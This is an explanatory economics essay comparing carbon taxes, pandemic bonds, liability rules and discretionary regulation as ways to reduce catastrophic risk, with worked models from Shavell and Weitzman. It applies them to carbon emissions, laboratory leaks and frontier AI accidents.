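# Automatic Mechanisms for Reducing Catastrophic Risk: Carbon Taxes, Pandemic Bonds and AI Liability Compared with Discretionary Regulation

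## What makes a risk-reduction mechanism automatic

An automatic mechanism for reducing risk is a tax, liability rule or financial contract with terms fixed in advance, so that an event or activity triggers a payment without a new policy decision. Under a carbon tax, a company owes money for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Under a liability rule, it owes damages to people its product has injured. A pandemic bond sends money to poor countries once an outbreak passes a stated size. The usual alternative is discretionary regulation, in which an official body decides, case by case or rule by rule, what to allow and when to act.

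Funding for disease outbreaks can be automatic or discretionary. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a discretionary fund for the first months of an emergency. Under *Contingency Fund for Emergencies*, the part of WHO's manual that governs the fund, the person managing the response submits a request with a plan and a budget, and a senior official must approve it before any money is released. The assistant director-general for emergency response, or a delegate, can approve up to $500,000, with a target of 24 hours. The head of the emergencies programme must approve larger sums. WHO had released $500,000 from the fund by 17 May 2026, the day it declared an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an international emergency. A larger amount came up for approval at an extraordinary meeting of the governing board of the Pandemic Fund, which gives countries grants for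 outbreak preparedness. According to the fund's press release of 2 June, carried by allAfrica as *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026), the board approved up to $220.6 million for countries that asked for it. About four-fifths of that was money already in projects in the region, which the fund allowed the countries to redirect.

The World Bank set up an automatic mechanism in 2017, when it sold pandemic bonds to investors. For a coronavirus, a payout required 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the Bank, and the outbreak also had to meet conditions on its length, spread and growth. According to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* (2020), AIR Worldwide, an independent firm that checked WHO's figures against the contract, reported on 17 April 2020 that COVID-19 had met every condition. This made $195.84 million payable without any official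 having to judge that the moment was right. An automatic mechanism can still be slow. The contract required at least twelve weeks to pass from the start of the outbreak, whereas WHO's officials aim to release their smaller sums within a day.

### The basic terms

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who choose it. The owner of a coal-fired power station keeps the revenue from its electricity, while its emissions contribute to warming that affects people all over the world. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax on each unit of an activity, equal to the harm that one more unit does to others. Suppose one more tonne of emissions does $100 of harm. If the tax is $100 per tonne, a company that can avoid emitting a tonne for $60 will do so, and a company that would have to spend $150 will emit and pay the tax. The government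 needs to estimate the harm, but it does not need to know either company's costs.

Liability can have a similar effect, although it is imposed after the harm occurs. Under negligence, a party is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies even if it took such care. If a company could spend $40,000 on a safety check that lowers the chance of a $10 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the check would reduce expected harm by $100,000. Under strict liability, the company would save that amount in expected damages, so the check is worth buying. It is also worth buying under negligence, provided a court would treat skipping it as careless. The company still bears the remaining 1 per cent risk under strict liability, and may scale back the activity for that reason, whereas under negligence a careful company owes nothing and the victims bear the risk.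 Both results assume that the company could pay $10 million in damages.

Insurance can weaken these incentives through moral hazard, which means having less reason to take care because someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers liability insurance chiefly as a way to make companies bear their externalities. It treats moral hazard as typically greater in liability insurance than in insurance against one's own injuries. People who might be hurt themselves have a reason to be careful whatever the policy pays.

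Investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their money to the insured party if a defined disaster occurs. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond matures, having earned interest for taking the risk. In May 2026 the World Bank (2026) priced a $200 million bond of this type to cover Jamaica against named storms. Its trigger is parametric, meaning that payment depends on measured quantities and no one has to assess the losses. A pandemic bond works in the same way but covers outbreaks. According to the Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021), the capital that investors lose pays for the response in eligible countries. The World Bank did not renew its pandemic bonds after they matured in July 2020, but private companies still offer parametric pandemic cover. Willard (2026), in *Aon and Munich Re launch parametric pandemic solution*, reports that the two companies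 began offering parametric pandemic reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to clients in Indonesia and the Philippines in November 2026.

### Why societies buy too little protection

Protection against a worldwide catastrophe is a public good because everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing. Each government therefore has reason to hope that another will pay. A country with one-hundredth of the world's people that pays for a safeguard by itself receives roughly one-hundredth of the benefit, so it would lose money even if the worldwide benefit were fifty times the cost. Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture, writes this gap as MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is the effort put into reducing the risk, MSB is the benefit to society of a little more effort, and MPB is the benefit of that extra effort to whoever makes it.

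The gap widens when most of the beneficiaries are not yet alive. This matters most for existential risks, which Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) defines as those that threaten humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that future people cannot vote, buy insurance or sue for damages. Liability requires a plaintiff and insurance requires a buyer, so both mechanisms can protect future people only if someone now living acts for them. The lecture also cites a model by the economist Charles Jones of how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. Some versions justify spending 1 per cent of GDP a year with no weight on future generations, and in the baseline version the figure is above 8 per cent. If those numbers are anywhere near right, societies are underspending even by the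 standard of their own living members, so neglect of future people cannot be the whole explanation.

Rarity is a separate difficulty. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, which is often enough for insurers to set a price and for a city to decide how many firefighters it needs. No comparable record exists for engineered pandemics. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes partly to psychology, because people discount events they cannot recall happening and their concern does not grow with the number of victims. The Global Priorities Project illustrates the second tendency with a 1992 study in which three groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, respectively, from drowning in oil ponds. Wiener also cites weak legal deterrence, and argues that the inability to learn from experience is the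 strongest reason for precaution.

Expert warnings may also fail to change behavior. Colo (2022), in *Cassandra's Curse*, models a group of people who each contribute to a shared harm after hearing from an expert whose advice they cannot verify. In the model's equilibrium, the advice conveys no information if the damage is mild or, even when it is severe, if enough people contribute to it. Everyone then acts on what they already believed.

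Governments have overcome such obstacles before. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances came into force in 1989, and the Global Priorities Project notes that nearly every state has ratified it, although the present generation pays and later ones receive many of the benefits. This precedent is encouraging, but scientists had already detected damage to the ozone layer by then, whereas governments cannot wait to observe human extinction before they negotiate.

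Outbreak funding is also short, though on a smaller scale. A WHO emergency director told member states that the contingency fund entered 2026 with $19.5 million and that WHO's emergency programme had a $553 million gap in 2024 and 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *Grim Warning of Dwindling Funds for Emergencies*. By mid-2026, WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026) still described the balance as critically low. Money that donors commit before a disaster is also scarce. The Center for Global Development puts it at 1.1 per cent of international crisis financing in 2022, up from 0.5 per cent in 2017, and Global Reinsurance reports a record $9.4 billion for 2024. That money also covers storms and other disasters, and the percentage measures how much financing donors arranged in advance, not whether the total was enough.

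An automatic mechanism reduces how often supporters of a policy have to win political approval for it. A legislature that passes a tax in a year when it is attentive to a risk does not need to be as attentive every year afterward. The free-rider problem remains, because enacting a tax or paying an insurance premium is itself a contribution to a public good.

### Deterring a risk and paying for the response

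Discussions of these mechanisms often confuse charging those who create a risk with compensating those it harms. A tax or a liability rule imposes a charge, which makes the risky activity more expensive, so people do less of it or do it more carefully. This effect doesn't depend on how the money is spent, so a carbon tax would cut emissions even if none of the revenue went to climate policy. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) applies the same reasoning to experiments that could start a pandemic. Liability also compensates victims, but any reduction in risk comes from the charge.

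A pandemic bond charges no one for creating risk. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for the World Bank's cover, and the investors who lost their capital in 2020 did not cause the outbreak. A careless laboratory or live-animal market would have paid no more because of the bond. The bond could reduce harm only by getting money to the response sooner. The World Bank limited the payout to response, so countries could not spend it on preparedness, and a neighbouring country that the disease had not yet reached could not receive any of it.

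Pandemic financing does much more good early in an outbreak, when contact tracing and isolation may still contain it, than later, when the money goes to hospital beds. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, observe that parametric contracts can pay within days or weeks, while insurance that reimburses proven losses typically takes months or years.

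The prospect of a payout can still affect behaviour slightly, sometimes for the worse. Madhav and colleagues describe how a government might impose weak controls because it expects help if they fail. The government might also look harder for cases to bring the payout closer, although Madhav and colleagues doubt that typical payouts would cover the cost of good surveillance. Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?*, written in October 2026 when the Ebola epidemic had killed more than 4,000 people, proposes building on the incentive to find cases. Countries that report an outbreak often suffer travel bans and lost trade, so it proposes a fund that would pay them promptly for reporting. Such a fund would reward disclosure but would not put a price on the conduct that starts outbreaks.

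### Degrees of automaticity

All of these mechanisms involve human decisions, but they differ in which decisions people make and whether people make them before or after the event.

| Mechanism | Who pays | When | On what event | Decisions that remain human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Companies that emit carbon dioxide or sell fuel | Each tax period | Each taxed tonne | The legislature sets the rate and exemptions; officials audit reported emissions |
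| Liability for harm done by AI | The liable company or its insurer | After the harm, sometimes years later | An injury that the rule covers | Victims choose whether to sue; courts decide cause, fault where it matters, and the sum |
| Pandemic bond | Donors pay premiums; investors lose capital | Premiums during the term; capital once the trigger is met | An outbreak that crosses set thresholds | Designers choose thresholds; health bodies count cases; a committee divides the money |

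Of the three mechanisms, the carbon tax requires the least judgment once it is in force. However, the legislature can cut the rate as easily as it set it, and may want to when the tax comes due (economists call this time inconsistency). Liability requires the most judgment at the time of payment, although how much depends on the legal standard. Strict liability is more automatic than negligence because the court doesn't have to decide whether the company took reasonable care.

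The bond is less mechanical than it looks. A death counts only if someone tests the patient and a government reports the result, and Madhav and colleagues note that laboratory capacity is often lowest in the countries that most need the money. After the trigger, a steering body whose voting members were Australia, Germany and Japan still had to divide the $195.84 million among 64 countries. It did so on 27 April 2020, and the countries had received all the money by the end of September.

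Other arrangements combine automatic rules with official discretion. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, set up a $500 million First Response Fund in June 2024. A WHO declaration of an international health emergency can start the fund's process, but a Gavi committee makes the final decision. The Think Global Health proposal would use the same declaration to trigger fixed payments, without assessing actual damage. Poorer countries would receive more, and high-income countries nothing. Madhav and colleagues are wary of such triggers because a declaration depends on expert judgment and political calculation, which makes the risk hard to price. Officials who know that money depends on their declaration may also become more or less willing to make it. The researchers consider this problem worse when the declaring agency is also a recipient. Using death counts as the trigger reduces that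 conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, since in 2020 WHO supplied the data for the World Bank's trigger and was also among the agencies that received the money.

People who stand to lose money under a mechanism have a strong interest in how much discretion it leaves. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* explains that investors who put $320 million on standby for three years through a World Bank facility's bonds required a precise, legally binding description of the circumstances in which they would lose it. Donors could accept looser terms, and gave the same facility a separate pot of cash that its steering body could release at its discretion. In 2018 and 2019 that pot paid $61.4 million towards two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for which the bonds paid nothing.

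## Deciding between a tax, a liability rule, a payout and a regulator

A designer has to decide which kind of instrument suits the risk before setting a tax rate or writing a payout trigger. Most of the standard tests come from two comparisons that economists made in the 1970s and 1980s, one between liability and safety regulation and the other between pricing an activity and limiting its quantity.

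### Liability or safety regulation

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Private parties often know more, which favours liability because it leaves decisions about care to them. Liability works less well when the injurer could go bankrupt or escape suit, because a party that expects to pay for only part of the harm will take too little care. Neither problem weakens a safety standard that the party must meet before it may operate.

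Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of suit into mathematical form. Suppose a party spends x on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm the accident would do. The cost to society is x + p(x)h, which is lowest when one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly a dollar. A party facing liability minimises a different sum:

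x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that victims sue, y is the party's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims are certain to sue and the assets cover the harm, the two sums are equal and liability produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the party spends too little on care. The regulator in the model knows the range of possible harms but not how much harm each party could cause, so it sets one standard to suit the average. That standard is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous.

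In Shavell's numerical example, harms range evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and a party that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−0.1x). The best uniform standard requires $86.12 of care from everyone, while the ideal amount ranges from about $69 for the safest parties to about $92 for the most dangerous. Liability does better than the standard when parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of facing suit, and also when they have $70,000 and a 65 per cent chance. At $60,000 and 50 per cent, the standard does better, because no party expects to pay more than $30,000 after an accident and so none spends more than about $80 on care.

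Liability can therefore still work when it is diluted a fair amount, but catastrophes lie far outside the range of the example. Suppose a laboratory with assets of $50 million could start a pandemic costing $1 trillion, and would have a 10 per cent chance of being sued if it did. Its expected loss from starting the pandemic would be $5 million, or 1/200,000 of the harm, so even a badly informed regulator could do better than liability.

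Regulators also sometimes know things that companies do not, such as the results of epidemiological research. Shavell extended the model to a case in which only the regulator knows one component of the harm. Companies that underestimate this component take too little care under liability, and if they underestimate it badly enough, regulation works better. In the worked example, where this component was at most $20,000, liability alone still worked better than regulation alone for parties with $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued.

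Shavell suggested that societies have roughly followed this logic. Liability covers cases such as a tree felled onto a neighbour's garage, where no authority could have known much about the tree and the person responsible is easy to identify and can usually pay. Governments heavily regulate risks such as asbestos and nuclear accidents, because losses can exceed a company's assets, a cancer may appear decades after the exposure and have several possible causes, and harm may be so dispersed that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Shavell acknowledged that the fit is only approximate, and the evidence for it consists of familiar examples rather than a systematic count.

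Liability has an advantage over regulation in administrative cost, because inspectors must be paid every year while courts cost money only after someone has been harmed. If care removed a danger completely, liability would prevent the accident and cost nothing to run. When cases do arise, though, they are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Ordinary insurance compensates people much more cheaply, so the justification for liability has to come largely from the accidents it deters.

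Courts also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that the risk of unpredictable verdicts discourages new firms, innovation and other useful activity. If society gains more from that activity than the companies do, it may be worth setting safety standards in advance, based on what officials can learn about each firm, even when every injurer could pay for the harm it caused.

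### Charging before the harm or after it

A tax on a risky activity is due whether or not an accident happens, so it avoids much of the problem of companies being unable to pay for the harm they cause. Consider a company with $50 million in assets and a one-in-10,000 chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm. It could never pay the full damages, but it could pay a tax of $1 million a year, which equals the expected annual harm. A tax also doesn't require anyone to trace the harm to its source and sue.

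The drawback of a tax is that the state has to estimate each taxpayer's expected harm in advance. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, uses the example of oil tankers. The expected harm from spills depends on the strength of the hull, the crew's training, whether a pilot boat guides the ship into port, and how much fishing and tourism there is nearby. A tax on each barrel carried reflects none of these factors. In Shavell's model, the tax leads shipowners to carry less oil but to take no precautions, because precautions would not lower their tax. Liability rewards every precaution that works, and the state only has to measure the harm from spills that occur.

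Whether a tax or a liability rule is better depends on how much the danger varies between parties and how often injurers escape suit. Shavell conjectured that taxes are better for pollution of the atmosphere, where a tonne of a given pollutant does much the same harm whoever emits it and victims can rarely prove its source, and that liability is better for oil spills, crane accidents and most other harms. The finding that taxed parties take no precautions depends on the assumption that the tax cannot vary with the precautions they take. Inspectors could verify some precautions and reduce the tax accordingly, although that would bring back some of the cost and judgment involved in regulation.

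### A price or a limit on quantity

A government that wants less pollution can charge for it or cap it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the government is unsure what pollution control will cost. With perfect information the choice would not matter, since for every cap there is a tax that produces the same result. But if cleaning up turns out to be more expensive than expected, companies facing a tax do less of it, which limits the cost but leaves more pollution, while companies under a cap clean up by the required amount whatever it costs.

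Weitzman measured the advantage of the price over the quantity limit as

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Δ (delta) is the expected net benefit under the price minus the expected net benefit under the limit, so a positive value favours the price. C″ is the slope of the marginal cost curve, or how much more each extra unit of clean air costs than the one before. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit curve, which is negative because each extra unit does less good than the one before. The variance σ² measures how far off the government's estimate of marginal cost is likely to be. A larger variance makes the choice of instrument matter more, but the two slopes determine which instrument is better. Uncertainty about the benefits does not appear because it affects both instruments equally unless it is correlated with uncertainty about the costs.

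Suppose C″ = 2, and the next unit of cleaning turns out to cost $4 more than the government expected. Under a fixed price, companies clean 2 units less. On average, those units would have cost $2 more than the price. If B″ = −1, they would have brought benefits of only $1 more than the price, so leaving them undone saves society $1 each, or $2 in all. If B″ = −4, they would have brought benefits of $4 more than the price, and leaving them undone loses society $4 in all. The formula averages over all such errors:

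| C″ | B″ | Δ | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | σ²(−1 + 2)/8 = σ²/8 | Price, by σ²/8 |
| 2 | −4 | σ²(−4 + 2)/8 = −σ²/4 | Quantity limit, by σ²/4 |

Where harm jumps at a threshold, the benefit of staying on the safe side changes abruptly, so B″ is a very large negative number and a limit works much better than a price. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a set price for flights would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might turn up, and Weitzman thought it clearly better to order airlines and the military to supply them, even if that cost more. Prices can also fail badly in more circumstances than limits can. Δ falls without bound if the benefit curve bends sharply or if marginal cost is nearly flat, but it rises without bound only in the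 rare case where both curves are nearly straight.

This argument for a limit depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere across a wide range, each additional unit of pollution adds the same expected harm. The expected benefit curve is then close to straight, which again favours a price. A possible threshold is therefore a weaker reason for a limit when nobody knows where it is, although it may be a good reason for a high tax.

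*Prices vs. Quantities* compares only a single price with a single limit. Weitzman conceded that there was no principled reason to exclude more elaborate schemes, such as a two-tier price, and justified the restriction by the simplicity of the two signals. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) considers a more elaborate scheme, a tax schedule equal to expected harm at each level of the harmful activity, and argues that it does better than a quantity limit when the state is uncertain about the harm. Such a tax could rise steeply near a suspected threshold, but it would work only as fast as companies responded to it, which matters if crossing the threshold even once is disastrous.

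A single price shifts the work to whichever companies can do it most cheaply. This advantage grows with the number of companies whose costs are independent and shrinks if they all use similar technology. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the analysis to several governments acting strategically and finds that, if their uncertainties are independent, each does best to apply the original formula to its own costs and benefits. A country that receives a small share of the worldwide benefit may therefore choose a price even when a limit would be safer for the world as a whole.

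### The kind of catastrophe

These tests take the injurer and the victims as given. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) instead classifies catastrophes by who causes them and who suffers from them. In a commons catastrophe, a group harms itself. Climate change is an unbalanced example, because some countries emit far more than others and future generations may suffer the most. In an external catastrophe, such as BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the victims did little or nothing to create the danger.

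Viscusi and Zeckhauser also separate catastrophes that a few parties could have prevented from those that depend on the actions of many. BP was in charge of its contractors and could have insisted on more prudent behaviour, but no such party controls the world's greenhouse gases. When many people depend on a few, Viscusi and Zeckhauser assign responsibility to the few. Billions of people may have used sprays that damaged the ozone layer, but a handful of producers made the chemicals, and their concerted action kept the losses modest. A designer who finds such a small group can often replace a tax on millions of people with a rule for a few companies.

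Viscusi and Zeckhauser recommend a portfolio of instruments for most catastrophes, with more reliance on liability and less on government regulators. Their proposal suits the oil spill unusually well because one company was in charge, the victims were identifiable and the defendant could pay large damages. It is less convincing for a small laboratory that could start a pandemic, because the laboratory could not pay large damages, although it too would be in sole charge.

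A payout is worth buying if the cash, when it arrives, would limit the harm or replace what victims have lost. Otherwise, the premium is better spent on prevention. Money can replace lost earnings or a destroyed building, and insurance should cover such losses where victims are unlikely to receive damages. No sum compensates a person for being killed, so for deaths the emphasis should be on prevention. A pandemic bond is unusual because its money arrives while deaths are still preventable.

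### The case for and against an official's discretion

A legislature can write terms only for events it has imagined. Weitzman described the ideal instruction as a schedule giving the right price or quantity for every state of the world, but dismissed it as impractical because it would be expensive to draw up, hard to understand and out of date by the time it was complete. An official who can respond to new facts does not need such a schedule, which is why the World Bank could spend discretionary cash on Ebola outbreaks for which its bonds did not pay out.

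Discretion is also valuable when harm is irreversible. Under a tax, anyone willing to pay may go ahead, and liability and payouts apply only after the event, whereas a regulator can forbid the activity. A ban can also take effect at once, while a price works only as companies adjust to it. A temporary ban gives officials time to find out how serious the danger is. Weitzman points out that the choice between a price and a limit would hardly matter if officials could revise their instructions continually and companies responded instantly. A mistaken price or limit does harm in proportion to how long it stays in force.

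A regulator, however, may know too little. In Shavell's model, the regulator sets a crude standard because it cannot see how companies differ, and a regulator of a new technology may also lack staff who understand it. Weitzman doubted the common claim that setting a tax takes less information than setting a limit, because getting either right requires the same knowledge. The information advantage lies mainly with liability, because a court measures the harm after it happens.

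A regulator may also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. In Weitzman's comparison, an executive agency that sets pollution charges could adjust more easily than a legislature that sets quantities, but might be more likely to give in to special interests. Fixing the terms in advance leaves fewer occasions on which lobbying can succeed, but it does not remove the pressure, because companies also lobby legislatures for tax exemptions.

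Regulators tend to leave catastrophes out of their calculations, which is the most relevant objection to relying on them here. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, found no public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation that tried to value pandemic mitigation, the prevention of bioterrorist attacks or the control of hostile or misaligned general AI. In some circumstances, the US Supreme Court has let agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. A yearly chance of one in 100,000 that 50 million people will die amounts to 500 expected deaths a year. At about $9 million per death, the figure Viscusi and Zeckhauser use, preventing them would be worth $4.5 billion a year, but an agency that rounded the risk to zero would count none of this benefit.

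Some economists doubt that such calculations mean anything. John Kay and Mervyn King argue that attaching probabilities to catastrophic pandemics or nuclear annihilation is misleading. People who share this view often turn to the precautionary principle, which in most versions calls for aggressive action against extreme threats even if nobody can tell how likely they are. Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers have to choose something, and that any choice implies a judgment about probability. Declining to pay for a safeguard, for example, implies that the danger is small. Phillips-Robins accepts that this argument does not make officials' estimates any better, and asks agencies to give written reasons alongside the numbers whenever a decision depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

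The essay proposed adding guidance on extreme risks to Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to agencies on analysing regulations. It also proposed an executive order requiring agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field. This requirement would make the search for risks automatic but let each agency decide how to respond.

Replacing a regulator with a tax does not fix the neglect of extreme outcomes, because officials still have to estimate the harm to set the rate. According to Phillips-Robins, some of the climate models behind the US government's social cost of carbon, its estimate of the damage done by one tonne of emissions, did not consider extreme outcomes. A carbon tax set at that figure would have the same omission.

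### Three risks compared

The table applies the tests to carbon emissions, a laboratory leak of a dangerous pathogen, and an accident caused by frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

| Test | Carbon emissions | Laboratory leak | Frontier AI accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Scientists and governments know the harm per tonne; companies know the cost of cutting it | The laboratory knows its own practices; outside experts may know the pathogen better | The developer, though it may understand its own system poorly |
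| Could the injurer pay? | Yes for a yearly tax; no for its share of extreme damage | Rarely, if the leak starts a pandemic | Yes for many accidents; no for a catastrophe |
| Would victims sue successfully? | Rarely, because nobody can trace the harm to one emitter | Rarely, if the origin of the outbreak is in dispute | Often, if records tie the harm to one system; less often if several systems contributed |
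| What does it cost to run? | Little, if the tax falls on fuel sellers | Inspections are costly for each site | There are few developers, but evaluation needs scarce expertise |
| Does harm jump at a threshold? | Not for one year's emissions, unless a tipping point is close | Yes, once infection spreads outside | Perhaps, at a level of capability that nobody can specify |
| What kind of catastrophe is it? | Unbalanced commons, with many causes | External, with one or a few causes | Mostly external, with few causes |
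| Would money afterwards help? | It pays for repairs and adaptation | Yes, if it arrives early enough to contain the outbreak | Yes for repairable losses; not for irreversible ones |
| What do the tests favour? | A tax | Safety rules, with a payout for the response | Liability for harm the developer could pay for; advance control above that |

The tests give the most consistent result for carbon. They favour a tax because there are many emitters, their costs of cutting emissions differ, each tonne does the same harm, and lawsuits are impractical. A nearby tipping point would strengthen the case for a cap, but one year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere, so governments can raise a tax that proves too low before the total changes much.

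For a laboratory leak, the tests conflict. Staff know whether they check the seals and report spills, which favors liability, but the tests of ability to pay and chance of suit weigh strongly against it. A laboratory could pay a flat charge on each experiment, but the charge would give it no reason to check the seals. Weitzman noted a similar difficulty with open-pit mines, where it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but easy to check whether the operator has installed the required equipment. Equipment rules then have an advantage over prices. The same applies to a laboratory, because an inspector can check its containment but nobody can directly measure its probability of starting a pandemic.

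The tests are most evenly divided on frontier AI. The knowledge test favours liability, since the developer has the system and the records of how it behaves. But if the developer underestimates the danger, liability will not make it careful enough, and a regulator that relies on the developer for information may make the same mistake. Concern about thresholds favours a limit, but a limit has to apply to something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, which may be a poor guide to danger. The small number of developers makes supervision practical, but it also weakens the usual argument for a price, because companies building similar systems probably have similar costs.

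Much of the disagreement over liability and regulation disappears once harms are sorted by size. If the developer could pay for the harm, liability is the natural choice, because the developer knows more about the risk than a regulator does and has a financial reason to act on what it knows. That knowledge counts for less when the harm is larger, because a company that would bear only a small fraction of the loss has little financial reason to use it. A poorly informed regulator will sometimes block useful work or approve something dangerous, but its rules will affect conduct that the threat of damages would not. The boundary between the two cases depends on the developer's assets and insurance, and a legislature can raise it by requiring more of either.

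## Setting a carbon tax and making its rate adjust itself

Charging every emitter the same rate per tonne can save a great deal compared with ordering equal cuts. Suppose two companies have to cut 50 tonnes between them. The first company's marginal cost rises by $1 with each tonne it cuts, so its tenth tonne costs about $10 and its fortieth about $40. The second company's marginal cost rises by $4 with each tonne. Under a tax of $40 a tonne, each company cuts until the next tonne would cost more than the tax, so the first cuts 40 tonnes and the second cuts 10. The total cost is the area under the two marginal cost lines:

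½ × 1 × 40² + ½ × 4 × 10² = 800 + 200 = $1,000

If a regulator ordered each company to cut 25 tonnes, the total would be much higher:

½ × 1 × 25² + ½ × 4 × 25² = 312.50 + 1,250 = $1,562.50

If both companies cut the same amount, the second spends about $100 on its last tonne, while the first could cut another tonne for about $25. But the government does need to know the companies' costs to predict how much a tax will reduce total emissions. If the second company's marginal cost actually rose by $8 with each tonne, it would cut only 5 tonnes, and the two companies' combined cut would be 45 tonnes.

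### What to tax

Governments usually tax fuel instead of measuring emissions, because a litre of a given fuel releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever someone burns it. Switzerland has had a levy on fossil fuels for heating, such as heating oil and natural gas, since 2008. According to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Imposition of the CO2 levy on thermal fuels*, a litre of heating oil releases 2.65 kg of carbon dioxide, so a levy of 120 Swiss francs a tonne adds about 30 centimes to the price of a litre. The levy is due at the border or when the fuel leaves an approved warehouse, so officials don't need to inspect boilers to collect it.

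A similar tax in the United States could cover close to 90 per cent of emissions by charging about 6,000 sources, according to *Pro Growth Carbon Tax* (2019), a paper that advocates one. The remaining emissions are harder to tax. For example, there are no sales records from which to calculate methane from cattle. Gases also differ in potency and in how long they stay in the atmosphere. Resources for the Future's *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a guide for US states, warns that converting other gases to carbon dioxide equivalents and applying the carbon price can badly misstate their harm.

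The choice of what to tax is also political. Switzerland's levy leaves out petrol and diesel, although motor fuel importers must offset part of the emissions these fuels produce.

### Estimating the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the future harm, minus any benefits, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A Pigouvian carbon tax would charge this amount. If Dₜ is the extra damage in year t and r is the discount rate, then

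social cost = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 at $190 in 2020 dollars, or about $240 in 2026 dollars. According to Resources for the Future, the EPA began with about 10,000 scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions up to the year 2300. For each one, it ran a climate model twice, once with an extra pulse of carbon dioxide and once without. It then estimated how much the difference in temperature and sea level would cost through deaths, lower crop yields, energy bills, coastal damage and lost labour, discounted those costs to the present and averaged the results.

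The discount rate matters so much because the damage lasts for centuries. At 2 per cent, the near-term rate behind the EPA's central estimate, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 3 per cent it counts as $52, and at 5 per cent as less than $8.

The federal government has since abandoned the estimate. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, a White House memorandum, Clark (2025) told agencies to put a monetary value on emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and said such cases would be "few to none". Clark argued that the uncertainties are too great for a dollar figure to be useful, including those about the discount rate, future growth and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Scientists do not seriously dispute that humans influence the climate. The discount rate and future growth are uncertain, but leaving the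 harm out in effect values it at zero. At least 15 US states had used a social cost of carbon by early 2026, and Canada and Germany have adopted the EPA's method in some form.

Academic estimates of the social cost of carbon range from about $2 to more than $1,200 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The low figure comes from *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026), which reports $7 per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The high figure comes from *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024). The social cost also depends partly on climate policy. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* reports an estimate of $66 from the 2023 version of DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model. The estimate falls to $50 if the world follows the model's optimal climate policy, because an extra tonne does less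 damage on a cooler planet.

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, examined why 1,823 estimates of that cost from 147 studies differ. Discounting accounted for about a quarter of the variation that their analysis explained, more than any other factor. Studies that used a discount rate below 2.5 per cent had a mean estimate of $231, compared with $107 for the rest. The estimates also depended heavily on how damage was modelled. In some models a hot year lowers output only in that year, while in others it also slows later growth, so the losses accumulate. Giving more weight to poor people's losses more than doubled the estimate on average.

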